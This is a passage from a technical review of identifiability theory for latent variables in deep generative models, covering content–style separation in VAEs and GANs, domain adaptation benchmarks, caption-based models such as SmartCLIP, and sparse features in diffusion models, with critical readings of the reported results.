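| Structured augmentations | A separate augmentation for each style variable, with settings that can be repeated | The augmented style variables are independent of content and of one another |
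| Noise strengths | Several views of each item, augmentations that move the chosen factors, and a record of their strengths | Fluctuations are Gaussian, and the factors respond differently to the strengths |
| Sparse influences | Unlabelled data, preferably with many observed variables | Latent variables are independent, and for any two, some observation depends on only the first |
| Diverse influences | At least two observed variables per latent one | Each latent variable strongly raises some observations and lowers others |
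| Class comparison | Class labels | Concepts occur in different sets of classes and are independent given the class |

Augmentations let the data collector create the necessary variation, but only for factors that someone already knows how to change. Sparse and diverse influences could in principle reveal factors nobody has thought of, but this depends on conditions on the true mixing function, which the collector cannot inspect.

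## How are the results built into deep generative models?

An identifiability theorem compares models that fit the data exactly and meet a list of conditions. To use it, a researcher has to turn each condition into part of a network or a term in the training loss. For unpaired domains, most attempts build on one of two designs. One is the VAE, described earlier. The other is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. Kong and colleagues used a VAE and Shrestha and Fu a GAN:

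| Condition | In the VAE | In the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits every domain | Reconstruction error and a penalty on the latent distribution | One discriminator for each domain |
| The mixing function is invertible | Encoder and decoder must undo each other | Follows in theory if the block sizes are right |
| Content has the same distribution everywhere | One Gaussian target for all domains | One noise source and one content network for all domains |
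| Content and style are independent | The Gaussian target has independent coordinates | Content and style start from separate noise |
| The style block is small | The researcher sets its size | A sparsity penalty shrinks it |

Domain variability has no row in the table because it concerns the true latent variables, which no architecture can change. As shown earlier, no finite set of domains satisfies it when style has a density.

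### A VAE for domain adaptation

Kong and colleagues designed their method, iMSDA, for multi-source domain adaptation. A classifier has labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example, and must learn to classify sketches that have no labels. The model works in four steps:

1. An encoder maps the input x to a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and draws ẑ = (ĉ, ŝ) from the corresponding Gaussian.
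2. A decoder reconstructs x from ẑ.
3. An invertible network for domain u, called a flow, converts the style ŝ into a standardised style s̃.
4. A classifier predicts the label from ĉ and s̃.

The flow transforms each style variable separately and preserves its order. If brightness in one domain is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and s̃ is standard Gaussian, a brightness of 3 becomes s̃ = (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2. In general, s̃ shows how an item ranks within its own domain. The classifier can therefore use style instead of discarding it, provided that the same rank is related to the label in the same way in every domain. The model also assumes that class proportions are the same in every domain.

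Training minimises

L = L_cls + α₁·L_ent + α₂·L_VAE

where L_cls is the classification error on labelled images. L_ent is the average entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled target images, so minimising it rewards confident predictions. L_VAE combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that pulls (ĉ, s̃) towards a standard Gaussian in every domain. This last term carries most of the theory, because it makes the model fit the data and gives the content block the same distribution everywhere.

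Kong and colleagues give another reason to keep the style block small. If each domain contains digits rotated by a particular angle, a model with too large a style block may match the 1s of one domain with the 9s of another.

### What the simulation can show

Kong and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with two content and two style variables, mixed by a two-layer network. The content variables were standard Gaussian, and the style variables were Gaussian with a different mean and variance in each domain.

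| Domains | MCC for style | R² for content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

They take the rising scores as confirmation of both theorems. But the style-dependent rotation discussed earlier fits such data perfectly, and a content score of 0.85 does not rule out a mild rotation. If the rotation angle is roughly normally distributed across images, with a standard deviation of τ radians, the best prediction of true content from learned content has an R² of exp(−τ²). A standard deviation of 23 degrees would give an R² of 0.85.

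The style scores have a similar problem. As the paper describes the simulation, both style variables have the same variance within a domain, so the data cannot rule out a rotation of the style plane by a fixed angle, as in the earlier example with three Gaussian domains. If the two variables are uncorrelated and equally spread over the pooled data, a model that recovers the style block perfectly but picks this angle at random would have an average MCC of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The reported MCC for nine domains is 0.91 ± 0.09 over three runs. Kong and colleagues also show a run in which learned and true variables match one to one, but the average is no better than recovering the block alone would produce.

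Among models that fit equally well, VAE training favours those in which different latent variables move the data in roughly perpendicular directions. This may explain why the content scores are as high as they are. The preference arises because the encoder represents uncertainty about each latent variable separately, which is accurate only if the directions are roughly perpendicular. Otherwise, an error in one variable can compensate for an error in another. Timilsina and colleagues cite 2019 work by Michal Rolínek and others showing this tendency in VAEs with Gaussian latent variables.

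If the true directions are nearly perpendicular, VAE training should therefore discourage the style-dependent rotation, because that rotation makes the effects of content and style overlap. But the simulation mixes the variables with a random network, so the directions may not be perpendicular. Some rotation could then reduce the overlap, which might keep the score below 1.

This preference alone does not explain why more domains help. Additional domains may rule out other errors, such as mistaking a combination of style variables for content because it hardly changes across three domains. They also widen the range of styles, so a rotated model needs a more complicated decoder. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

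### Where the benchmark gains come from

For real images, Kong and colleagues used PACS, which has 9,991 images in seven classes, and Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images in 65 classes. Each dataset has four domains, and they used each domain in turn as the unlabelled target. Training a VAE on high-resolution images is difficult, so they applied it to features from a ResNet image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The mixing function and the decoder in this experiment therefore output feature vectors rather than images.

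The average accuracies, in percent, show how much each term of the loss contributes:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 91.25 | 74.11 |
| iMSDA, classification loss only | 82.11 | 67.20 |
| iMSDA, with the entropy loss | 92.01 | 75.77 |
| iMSDA, with the entropy and VAE losses | 93.48 | 76.19 |

The entropy loss adds 9.9 points on PACS and 8.6 on Office-Home, while the VAE loss adds 1.5 and 0.4. Even without the VAE loss, the model beats the best earlier method on both datasets. In that case the decoder need not reconstruct the features, and the content need not have the same distribution in every domain, so the identifiability theorems do not apply and cannot explain most of the gain.

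The entropy loss can be explained more simply, without latent variables. If target images form clusters by class, a decision boundary through the middle of a cluster produces many uncertain predictions. Minimising entropy moves the boundary into the gaps between clusters. The classifier also needs the labelled domains because minimising entropy does not ensure that each cluster receives the correct label.

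The VAE loss may still help on difficult targets. On PACS it raised accuracy on cartoons from 89.0% to 92.5% and on sketches from 87.3% to 89.2%, but on Office-Home's clip art accuracy fell slightly, from 61.8% to 61.4%. The gains could come from better separation of content and style, from the way any reconstruction loss stops the encoder from discarding information, or both. A comparison with an ordinary VAE loss that does not divide the latent space would help distinguish these two effects.

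The datasets also have fewer domains than the theory requires. Kong and colleagues used four style variables, so their theorem on single style variables requires nine domains and their block result requires five, but both datasets have four. With two style variables, four domains would be enough for the block result, but accuracy on PACS was slightly lower, at 92.7%. With eight style variables, it was 92.1%. They attribute the drop with two variables to a lack of capacity to represent the changes between domains, and the drop with eight to unnecessary influence of the domain on the latent variables. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially on sketches, where accuracy with eight style variables was 86.2% ± 5.2.

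### Later methods for domain adaptation

In 2023, Li and colleagues improved on iMSDA with a model called SIG, which drops the order-preserving flow and allows class proportions to differ between domains. SIG divides the latent variables into four blocks, according to whether they depend on the domain, the label, both or neither. The classifier receives the domain and the two blocks that depend on the label.

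In a simulation with two style variables, Li and colleagues measured how well the learned style block predicted the true style. The error was 0.13 with two domains, below 0.07 with three or four, and about 0.04 with five to eight. The drop after two domains fits the theoretical minimum of three for recovering a two-variable block.

| Dataset | iMSDA | SIG |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| ImageCLEF | 90.0% | 90.3% |
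| Office-Home | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| DomainNet | 47.5% | 53.0% |

The largest gain is on DomainNet, which has more classes and larger differences between domains. For this dataset, Li and colleagues also added a cross-attention module and an alignment method from earlier work. On every dataset, they added a loss that brings together the latent codes of the same class in different domains. In place of target labels, this loss uses the model's own predictions, with more weight on classes that the model predicts confidently. Removing the loss reduced accuracy on Office-Home, so, as with iMSDA, better accuracy is weak evidence for the theorem about the latent blocks.

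SIG's theory counts each combination of domain and class as a value of u, so three labelled PACS domains with seven classes provide 21 values. This could meet the required number if few variables change, but the distributions must also differ in linearly independent ways.

### Dividing the variables around the label

Ng and colleagues started from the label instead of the division into content and style. In a network of causes and effects, the *Markov blanket* of a label consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. These variables contain all the information in the network that helps predict the label. In their example, the label is whether a PACS image shows a horse. A horse's head is among the features that determine the label, and a saddle is an effect of the label. Some parts of the background also influence the effects, while others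 have no direct connection.

Recovering the Markov blanket as a single block is not enough if the probability of the label given these variables changes between domains. Suppose saddles appear in 40% of horse pictures and 5% of other pictures in every domain. If half of the labelled pictures show horses, a labelled picture with a saddle has an 89% chance of showing one. If only a tenth of the target pictures show horses, the chance for a target picture with a saddle is 47%. A classifier trained on the labelled pictures would therefore be overconfident that target pictures with saddles show horses.

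The method therefore recovers three separate blocks: causes z_pa, effects z_ch and other causes of the effects z_sps. The probability of a label y is then proportional to

P(z_ch | y, z_sps) · P(y | z_pa)

and each factor can change between domains. Unlabelled target images can reveal how they have changed. In the example, if 8.5% of target pictures contain saddles, the share of horses p must satisfy

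0.40p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.085

which gives p = 0.10. The general theorem assumes that the distributions of the effects change through only a few parameters and that the class distributions are linearly independent. Different combinations of classes then cannot produce the same unlabelled data.

Separating the three blocks requires a further condition on the network of latent variables. If one variable is linked to another and to all of that variable's neighbours, changes across domains may not separate the two. Ng and colleagues therefore assume that no such pair spans two blocks. If there are two or more latent variables, a benchmark with four domains cannot meet their variability condition, described earlier.

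The GAMA model uses three VAEs. One encodes the ResNet features, one models how the causes determine the label, and one models how the label and the other causes determine the effects. GAMA outperformed iMSDA by about one percentage point on Office-Home, which would put its average near 77%, slightly below SIG's reported 77.8%. On PACS photographs, it reached 98.8%, compared with iMSDA's 98.5%. GAMA's more general theory has therefore brought only a small gain on these benchmarks. In an ablation, removing the VAEs for the label and its effects reduced accuracy, which suggests that modelling the changes around the label helps.

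### GANs with separate content and style

In domain adaptation, the latent variables only need to support a classifier. Image generation is a more visible test of whether content and style are separated, because a user can hold the content fixed, change the style and look at the result. VAEs tend to produce blurry images at high resolution, so researchers turned to GANs.

An early method, from *Multi-Domain Image Generation and Translation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Shaoan Xie and colleagues, 2023), uses essentially the same model of content and style as iMSDA and keeps the domain's influence as small as possible. A mask selects which latent coordinates the domain can change, so the researcher only has to choose the total number of coordinates. According to Shrestha and Fu, who call the method I-GAN, no theorem supports the mask. The theory also requires the same independence and number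 of domains as iMSDA's.

Shrestha and Fu replaced this method in 2024 with one that allows dependence within each block. They first considered a direct approach: train an encoder, match the distributions of its content outputs across domains, and penalise dependence between content and style. This is expensive, and the distributions to be matched keep changing during training. Their GAN avoids the problem by working in the opposite direction. One network turns Gaussian noise into content for all domains, and a separate network for each domain turns other noise into style. A shared generator combines them into an image:

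x̂ = ĝ(ĉ, ŝ)

Equal content distributions and independence now hold by construction, so the discriminators only have to compare generated images with real ones. Shrestha and Fu prove that a perfect fit also makes the generator invertible if the block sizes are correct and the latent spaces have no holes. When the sizes are too large, their proof has to assume invertibility, which they did not enforce in the experiments.

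They reserved 384 outputs for content and 128 for style, and added the sum of the absolute values of the style outputs to the loss. This encourages unused style outputs to become zero. The sum only approximates the number of style outputs in use, because it also falls when they all shrink together, and the generator can compensate for this by amplifying them.

### What happens when the style block is too large

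Shrestha and Fu trained their models on animal faces (AFHQ, with cats, dogs and wild animals as domains) and human faces (CelebA-HQ, with women and men, and CelebA, with seven domains). In AFHQ, content should represent pose, and style should represent the kind of animal. Without the sparsity penalty, changing the content noise hardly changed the pose of generated cats, because the style block had captured nearly all the variation, as the theory predicts when that block has more dimensions than it needs. With the penalty, the pose varied with content and the type of cat varied with style.

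I-GAN kept the pose fixed as intended but produced almost the same cat for every sample of style. In the table, FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Style diversity is the average perceptual difference (LPIPS) between images with the same content and different styles.

| Method | FID, AFHQ | FID, CelebA-HQ | FID, CelebA | Diversity, AFHQ | Diversity, CelebA-HQ | Diversity, CelebA |
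|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | 8.17 | 5.89 | 72.10 | – | – | – |
| I-GAN | 6.28 | 5.91 | 5.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shrestha and Fu | 6.19 | 5.70 | 5.27 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The two methods that separate content and style produce images of nearly the same quality, but the new method scores three to five times higher on diversity. Diversity alone does not show that the blocks are separate, because a style block that also controlled pose would change the images more and raise the score. The evidence that pose stays fixed comes from looking at selected images.

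The same generator can translate an existing image into another domain. An optimiser first searches for the content and style that best reproduce the image, and the generator then combines this content with a style from the target domain. Compared with StarGANv2, a system built specifically for translation, this method had a better (lower) FID on AFHQ (13.7 against 16.8) but a worse one on CelebA-HQ (16.6 against 13.7). Training the model took 27 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 51 hours for StarGANv2.

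Like the constraints it implements, this GAN cannot exclude the style-dependent rotation.

### Testing orthogonality with random probes

In 2026, Timilsina and colleagues added the condition that content and style move the image in perpendicular directions. As shown earlier, this excludes the rotation if the true mixing function also has this property. Their penalty is

L_orth = ‖J_sᵀJ_c‖² / (‖J_s‖² · ‖J_c‖² + ε)

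where J_c and J_s contain the derivatives of the generated image with respect to learned content and style, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and ε is a small constant. The penalty is 0 when all content directions are perpendicular to all style directions. Without the denominator, the generator could reduce the penalty simply by making all derivatives smaller.

Calculating these matrices in full is impractical. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and the standard method needs one backward pass through the generator for each. Timilsina and colleagues instead draw a random vector v with as many entries as the image. The entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A single backward pass from the weighted sum v·ĝ(ĉ, ŝ) gives both J_cᵀv and J_sᵀv. Because the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix, the average of

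(J_sᵀv)(J_cᵀv)ᵀ

over many such probes is J_sᵀJ_c. A modest number of probes can then replace the 196,608 passes.

With only one probe, the numerator equals the product in the denominator, so the estimate is almost exactly 1 for any generator and training receives no useful signal. With K Gaussian probes, perfectly perpendicular blocks give an estimate of about 1/K instead of 0. The method can still favour perpendicular directions, but the measured penalty overstates the remaining overlap.

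To allow dependence between content and style, the model also feeds part of the content noise into the style network. This creates a difficulty for the theory because both networks are supposed to be invertible, so the shared noise can be recovered from both ĉ and ŝ. The learned blocks therefore share information by design, and the generator is never trained on a content and a style with conflicting values of the shared noise. But combining the style of one image with the content of another generally requires such pairs.

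In a controlled test, Timilsina and colleagues coloured handwritten digits in one domain and their backgrounds in the other, with colours that depended on the digit. With the penalty, their model could change the digit and keep the colour. Without it, the colour changed too. On real images they translated between domains and obtained these scores:

| Method | FID, AFHQ | FID, CelebA-HQ | Diversity, AFHQ | Diversity, CelebA-HQ |
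|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGANv2 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 0.358 | 0.315 |
| I-GAN | 17.6 | 19.7 | 0.370 | 0.200 |
| Shrestha and Fu | 10.5 | 24.6 | 0.411 | 0.283 |
| Timilsina and colleagues | 7.1 | 12.9 | 0.439 | 0.311 |

The new method has the best image quality on both datasets. The comparison holds only within this table, which lists an FID of 24.6 for Shrestha and Fu's method on CelebA-HQ, while they reported 16.6. When translating cats into dogs, I-GAN tended to keep the cat's ear shape, and the model without the orthogonality penalty often changed the dog breed that the style was meant to specify. These examples suggest that the penalty improves the separation of style in practice, despite the gap in the theory.

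The base network may also contribute. Timilsina and colleagues trained the content–style GANs on StyleGAN2-ADA. They note that StyleGAN2 already includes a smoothness penalty that favours perpendicular directions, so the earlier methods may have had some of the same advantage even though no theorem required it.

All these image generators are GANs, which can be unstable during training and produce images with too little variety. Timilsina and colleagues point to diffusion and flow-matching models as better generators, but say the orthogonality condition is not straightforward to add to them. A standard diffusion model builds an image from noise over many steps, and the noise has as many dimensions as the image or its compressed code. The model therefore has no small content and style blocks whose derivatives a researcher could compare in a single pass.

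## What can be guaranteed when language describes or steers the latent variables?

Users can steer a diffusion model with a written prompt, even though it has no small style block to adjust, and many widely used image encoders learn from captions. Language enters the theory in three ways. A caption can serve as a partial view of an image, like the views in the multimodal theorems, and the theorems on captions recover blocks of latent variables. A prompt can serve as an auxiliary variable, because changing its words changes the distribution of the latent variables behind the image. The theorem on prompts aims to recover single variables. Text can also be the data, with latent variables such as topic and sentiment behind it. The guarantees then range from recovering blocks, to recovering latent variables up to a linear map, to recovering single discrete variables.

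### Captions that each mention a few concepts

Suppose a photograph shows a teddy bear on a chair with a pen in its paw. One caption mentions the bear and the pen, and another mentions the bear and the chair. CLIP's training loss pulls the image's code towards the code of each caption. The image's code can match both perfectly only if all three codes leave out the pen and the chair.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SmartCLIP*, avoid this loss by letting each caption select the part of the image's code that it has to match. Their model is

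z_T = m ⊙ z_I, image = g_I(z_I, ε_I), caption = g_T(z_T, ε_T)

z_I holds the concepts in the image, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the caption depends only on the concepts that m selects. The private variables ε_I and ε_T stand for things like image lighting and caption grammar. The masks resemble the content selectors of Yao and colleagues, who assume that the analyst knows which views depend on the same latent variables. Captions aren't labeled with the concepts they omit, so SmartCLIP infers the mask from the caption.

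The learner looks for an image encoder f_I, a text encoder f_T and a mask function m̂ such that

f_I(image) ⊙ m̂(caption) = f_T(caption)

for every pair. Among these solutions, it chooses one whose masks contain as few ones as possible. The encoders must be invertible, so the text encoder cannot shrink the mask by ignoring the pen.

The theorem has two conditions. Both generating functions must be smooth and invertible, and every mask must be possible for every setting of the concepts. The learner then recovers, as a block, the concepts that each mask selects, as well as the union and the intersection of any set of masks:

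| | Bear | Chair | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second caption | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intersection | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The union of the two captions' concepts shows that the image's code keeps all three concepts. The intersection isolates the bear, although neither caption mentions the bear alone. The captions do not isolate the pen, because a model can replace "pen" with "pen plus bear" and still match both. A third caption mentioning the chair and the pen would separate all three concepts.

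The condition on masks is hard to meet literally, since captions rarely mention a pen when the picture has none. Xie and colleagues suggest restricting the theory to compatible combinations or collecting more captions for each image. The condition on the text generator is harder to satisfy. It implies that a caption selecting the bear determines the exact value of the bear concept, but the words "a teddy bear" leave its size and pose open. If size and pose count as private to the image, only the kind of object remains. That is discrete, so the smooth theory no longer applies.

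### How SmartCLIP performs

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ShareGPT4V, a set of about a million images with long captions. A small network reads the caption and outputs the mask, and a penalty on the sum of its entries keeps it sparse. In the contrastive loss, SmartCLIP applies each candidate caption's own mask to the image before comparing the two. If each image kept the mask of its own caption, the encoder could find the right caption by comparing masks without using the image. Performance dropped sharply with the standard contrastive loss.

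The table shows how often the correct item came first, in percent, for the larger of two model sizes. COCO and Flickr30K have short captions and Urban1k has long ones. Long-CLIP is an earlier version of CLIP for long captions.

| Task | CLIP | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | Long-CLIP | SmartCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, find the caption | 56.1 | 37.9 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| COCO, find the image | 35.4 | 23.1 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
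| Flickr30K, find the caption | 48.5 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 63.9 |
| Flickr30K, find the image | 28.0 | 17.9 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| Urban1k, find the caption | 68.7 | – | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| Urban1k, find the image | 52.8 | – | 86.1 | 90.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on long captions made retrieval with short captions much worse. This fits the argument that long captions teach the model to bundle concepts together, although a mismatch between training and test captions would have a similar effect. Training on COCO with five captions per image instead of one raised accuracy at finding Flickr30K captions from 53.6% to 56.4%, but accuracy at finding images from long captions fell from 89.3% to 86.5%.

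On ImageNet, where the class names are often single words, SmartCLIP classified photographs slightly less accurately than the original CLIP (72.5% against 75.3%). On road signs, whose names are longer, it was slightly more accurate (52.4% against 50.2%). The image generator SDXL produced images from long captions that were slightly more similar to the real ones with SmartCLIP as its text encoder than with Long-CLIP (0.414 against 0.401 on a similarity score). None of these tests measures whether the outputs a caption selects contain only the concepts it mentions.

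### Captions with errors

SmartCLIP's model allows captions to omit concepts but not to get them wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) models both problems. It calls omission *selection bias* and error *perturbation bias*, as when a caption describes a black object as red.

The effect of such errors follows from the alignment argument for two modalities. Suppose a tenth of black cars are captioned as red. Any code that depends on colour then differs between image and caption in those pairs, so a perfectly aligned code must exclude colour, just as it excludes style that changes between views. In practice, training does not reach perfect alignment, and a colour word that is right nine times out of ten still helps to match pairs, so the encoder may keep some colour information.

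Losing the unreliable concepts can be useful. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* describes misalignment as a regulariser that directs the model towards stable concepts that image and text share. A system that recognises car models benefits if its code ignores paint, but a search engine needs the colour to find a "red car". SmartCLIP suits the search engine better because it keeps every concept that some caption mentions, but this requires accurate captions.

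CLIP also often confuses captions that differ in word order, such as "a bulb in the grass" and "grass in a bulb". *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the basic image–text theorem to captions that consist of a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a continuous vector. Encoders with the lowest loss still recover the shared block. But the paper also proves that some text encoders reach the same loss while giving a caption the same code after words are swapped, replaced or added.

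The two results are compatible only if the training data do not include both captions with different shared content. If they did, an encoder that recovers the content would have to give the captions different codes. The encoder can ignore the swap if "grass in a bulb" never occurs in training. Block recovery is therefore guaranteed only for captions like those in the training data, not for unusual combinations of familiar words. Chen and colleagues suggest training with more of these altered captions as negatives.

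### Language models that learn new modalities from pairs

Some data sets pair text with images, 3D scans or touch recordings, but few include all of these for the same object. Yao and colleagues left open how to combine views of different objects. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, give a condition under which separate sets of pairs are enough.

Take touch as the target modality, and let c be the latent variables it shares with its partners, text and images. For each partner j, let A_j be the matrix of derivatives of the partner's data with respect to c. The condition is that no change of c is invisible to all partners:

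if A_j·v = 0 for every partner j, then v = 0

Suppose c consists of softness and roughness. Captions mention only softness, so A_text = (1, 0), and images show only roughness, so A_image = (0, 1). Captions and images together cover the whole block, though neither does alone.

The proof shows that the true shared block c does not depend on the learned private block ŝ. Let B contain the derivatives of c with respect to ŝ. In the learned model, changing ŝ leaves every partner's data unchanged, so A_j·B = 0 for each partner j. By the condition, B is then zero, so c depends only on the learned shared block. The guarantee applies to blocks as a whole, and an appendix extends it to single variables.

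The theorem covers only sharing that can be detected from the available pairs. If the fine curvature of an object affects scans and touch but never captions, text–scan and text–touch pairs cannot be used to establish that scans and touch share it. The definition of shared variables also includes those that only influence another modality's variables, but the proof step that holds the other modality's data fixed works only for variables that both modalities contain.

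Li and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen3-Omni, a language model that handles text, images, video and sound. They left the model unchanged and trained separate encoders and decoders to add 3D scans and touch. In the first stage, the encoder and decoder for each modality learn to reconstruct its data, while a contrastive loss aligns the shared codes of each pair of modalities. A mask selects the part of the new modality's code that is relevant to the paired modality. In the second stage, the paired modality's decoder turns the selected code into a substitute input for the language model.

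On ModelNet40, a benchmark for classifying 3D objects, the method reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for a simple adapter and 53.4% for the best earlier 3D language model tested. The method trained about eight times as many parameters as the adapter, so the gain may not come from the alignment. Its accuracy fell to 54.7% without the contrastive loss and to 4.1% without reconstruction, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. On a touch benchmark, where GPT-4 scores descriptions from 1 to 10, the method scored 5.22, compared with 5.03 for a model built for touch.

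### Prompts as an auxiliary variable

In text-to-image generation, the prompt can serve the same role as domain labels in the theorems on unpaired data. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, combine this idea with *causal minimality*, the principle of preferring the simplest causal model that explains the data, which here means the one with the fewest links between concepts.

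Their model has several levels. The text D comes first, followed by abstract visual concepts Z₁, more detailed concepts Z₂ and so on, down to the image. They describe an abstract concept as the result of its parts, since an image shows a bicycle only if its wheels, frame and handlebars are arranged correctly. To generate an image, the model works in the opposite direction, from text to image, and samples each level given the one above.

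At the top level, the block result for changing variables applies: n + 1 sufficiently different values of a text variable identify the n concepts it affects as a block. Intersecting the blocks of different text variables can then isolate single concepts:

| Text variable | Possible values | Concepts it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | horse, tiger, sheep | body shape, coat |
| Pattern | striped, spotted, plain | coat, colour |
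| Age | newborn, young, old | colour, body shape |

The sparsity condition requires every concept to have a set of text variables that have only that concept in common. For example, animal and pattern both affect the coat but share no other concept, pattern and age share only colour, and animal and age share only body shape. Each of these variables affects two concepts, so it needs at least three values. A word that is either present or absent has two values, which is enough for one concept. If knights and horses always appear together in the data, a model will learn them as a single concept.

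The guarantee at this level is component-wise and covers only concepts that the text changes. It therefore avoids the problem with unpaired domains, where a rotation could mix style into the fixed content.

To reach the lower levels, Kong and colleagues treat the recovered Z₁ as an auxiliary variable for Z₂, and then repeat the step. This conflicts with the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts at every level, and that Z₁ affects the image only through Z₂. If the same Z₂ could occur with two values of Z₁, the image would not determine Z₁, so each Z₂ must occur with exactly one value of Z₁. This makes it impossible to compare the density of the same Z₂ under several values of Z₁, as the variability condition requires.

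A Z₁ recovered from the image contains no information that the image lacks, which is the limit that Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner pointed out. As written, the theorem also assumes that the image determines the text, which would rule out recovering the top level too. The argument for the top level still holds if several prompts can lead to the same image. Recovering the lower levels needs a different argument.

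### Sparse features in trained diffusion models

The experiments in *Beyond the Black Box* use trained models, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4, and follow the theory only loosely. Kong and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, here ten of 5,120 at a time. They trained one autoencoder at each of three stages of image generation, from very noisy to nearly finished, and treated the stages as levels of the hierarchy. They then used a standard causal discovery algorithm to link features across stages.

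The theorem concerns a model that fits the data exactly and has few links between concepts. A sparse autoencoder has a different kind of sparsity, which limits how many features are active at once. Nothing guarantees that these features are the true latent variables. Kong and colleagues say that the sparse autoencoder approximates the theorem's condition.

The features appear to range from coarse to fine. In pictures of a cat, one feature from the noisiest stage covered the whole face, and one from the last stage covered the eyes. Switching off the strongest feature changed the image by 0.220 on a perceptual scale at the noisiest stage, 0.020 at the middle stage and 0.002 at the last. Part of this difference may arise because an early change has more steps left to spread.

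The features also gave useful control over generated images. Strengthening a feature for a whole drink while suppressing one for ice cubes produced a new drink without ice. Suppressing a feature for nudity reduced the share of images that a detector flagged from 17.8% to 0.25% on one benchmark and from 98.7% to 0.66% on another, with little loss of quality on ordinary prompts. On other benchmarks, some existing methods did as well or better. Such control does not establish component-wise recovery, because a feature that mixes several latent variables can also change an image usefully.

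The results depended on the number of active features. With 100 active features, the image regions of different features overlapped more than with ten (0.235 against 0.089). With four, the features covered 26% of the image instead of 48%. The theorem does not predict how many active features work best.

### Text with dependent content and style

When text itself is the data, content and style are rarely independent. A positive review calls food "tasty" and a film "thrilling". Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, study how to change the sentiment of a sentence while keeping its topic. In their model, the domain u affects both blocks and content affects style:

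c ~ p(c | u), s ~ p(s | c, u), x = g(c, s)

Content c differs from style in having a wider influence on the text. The usual definitions don't apply because neither the value nor the distribution of content stays fixed. The data x are the numbers in the word vectors, and the theorem requires each style variable to affect fewer of these numbers than each content variable does. Structural sparsity, by contrast, restricts every latent variable. The learner fits the data while minimizing the number of non-zero entries in the style columns of the Jacobian.

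For example, suppose x consists of six numbers. Two depend only on the topic c, and the other four are different functions of c and the sentiment s, so the true style column has four non-zero entries. Suppose another model uses one of the four mixed numbers as its content and c as its style. Changing this model's style leaves that number unchanged but changes the other five, so its style column has five non-zero entries. The learner therefore selects the true model, which has fewer.

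The argument can fail with fewer observed numbers. If one number depends on c alone and only two depend on both variables, the true and false style columns each have two nonzero entries. The distribution does not distinguish them either, because the model allows any dependence between content and style. As with structural sparsity, the theorem excludes the false model by assuming that no zeros arise from cancellation. Sentences contain many more numbers, so ties are less likely.

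Under these conditions, the first theorem guarantees that the learner recovers content as a block. A second theorem guarantees the same for style if the learner also minimises the overlap between what content and style affect. It requires that no content variable affects everything that a style variable affects, and vice versa. The six-number example fails this condition because the topic affects all the numbers that sentiment affects, so a model could use s + c as its style.

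Yan and colleagues argue that style affects fewer words than content does, since tense, for example, mainly affects verbs. But sentiment raises the same difficulty as the triangle drawings, because a word like "awful" can appear almost anywhere in a sentence, so sentiment may influence every position.

### Changing the sentiment of reviews

Yan and colleagues built these ideas into a VAE called MATTE. One network separates style into a part that depends on content and a remainder s̃. To change a sentence's sentiment, the model replaces its s̃ with the average s̃ of sentences with the desired sentiment, then computes the new style from that average and the original content. The new wording can then suit the subject, such as "tasty" in a positive restaurant review or "thrilling" in a positive film review.

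The main score combines how strongly a classifier detects the desired sentiment with how many words the new sentence shares with the original.

| Method | IMDB (films) | Yelp (restaurants) | Amazon (products) | Yahoo (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without sentiment labels | 20.0 | 21.2 | 30.1 | 20.3 |
| MATTE | 25.9 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 29.0 |
| Method trained with sentiment labels | 32.1 | 35.4 | 47.7 | 38.7 |

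MATTE had the best combined score among the methods without labels, but it changed the sentiment in only 32% to 38% of sentences. To reverse the sentiment of "This guy is an awful actor", an earlier method described the actor as "flavorful", while MATTE used "amazing".

On Yelp, the effects of the separate terms agree with the roles the theory gives them. A version that treated content and style as independent succeeded in changing the sentiment of 62% of sentences but kept little of the original wording, with an overlap score of 26. Modelling the dependence raised the overlap to 49 but lowered the success rate to 22%. Adding the penalty on style's influence raised the overlap to 56 and lowered the success rate to 13%, and adding the penalty on shared influence raised the success rate to 34%. The experiment has no true latent variables for comparison, so these changes could also reflect an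 ordinary trade-off between changing more words and changing fewer.

### Hidden states behind discrete tokens

A mixing function from continuous latent variables to sentences cannot be invertible, even if words are treated as continuous vectors. A fixed vocabulary gives only finitely many sentences of limited length, while a continuous latent variable takes infinitely many values, so infinitely many latent values must produce the same sentence. If the mixing function is continuous and the latent space is connected, every latent value produces the same sentence.

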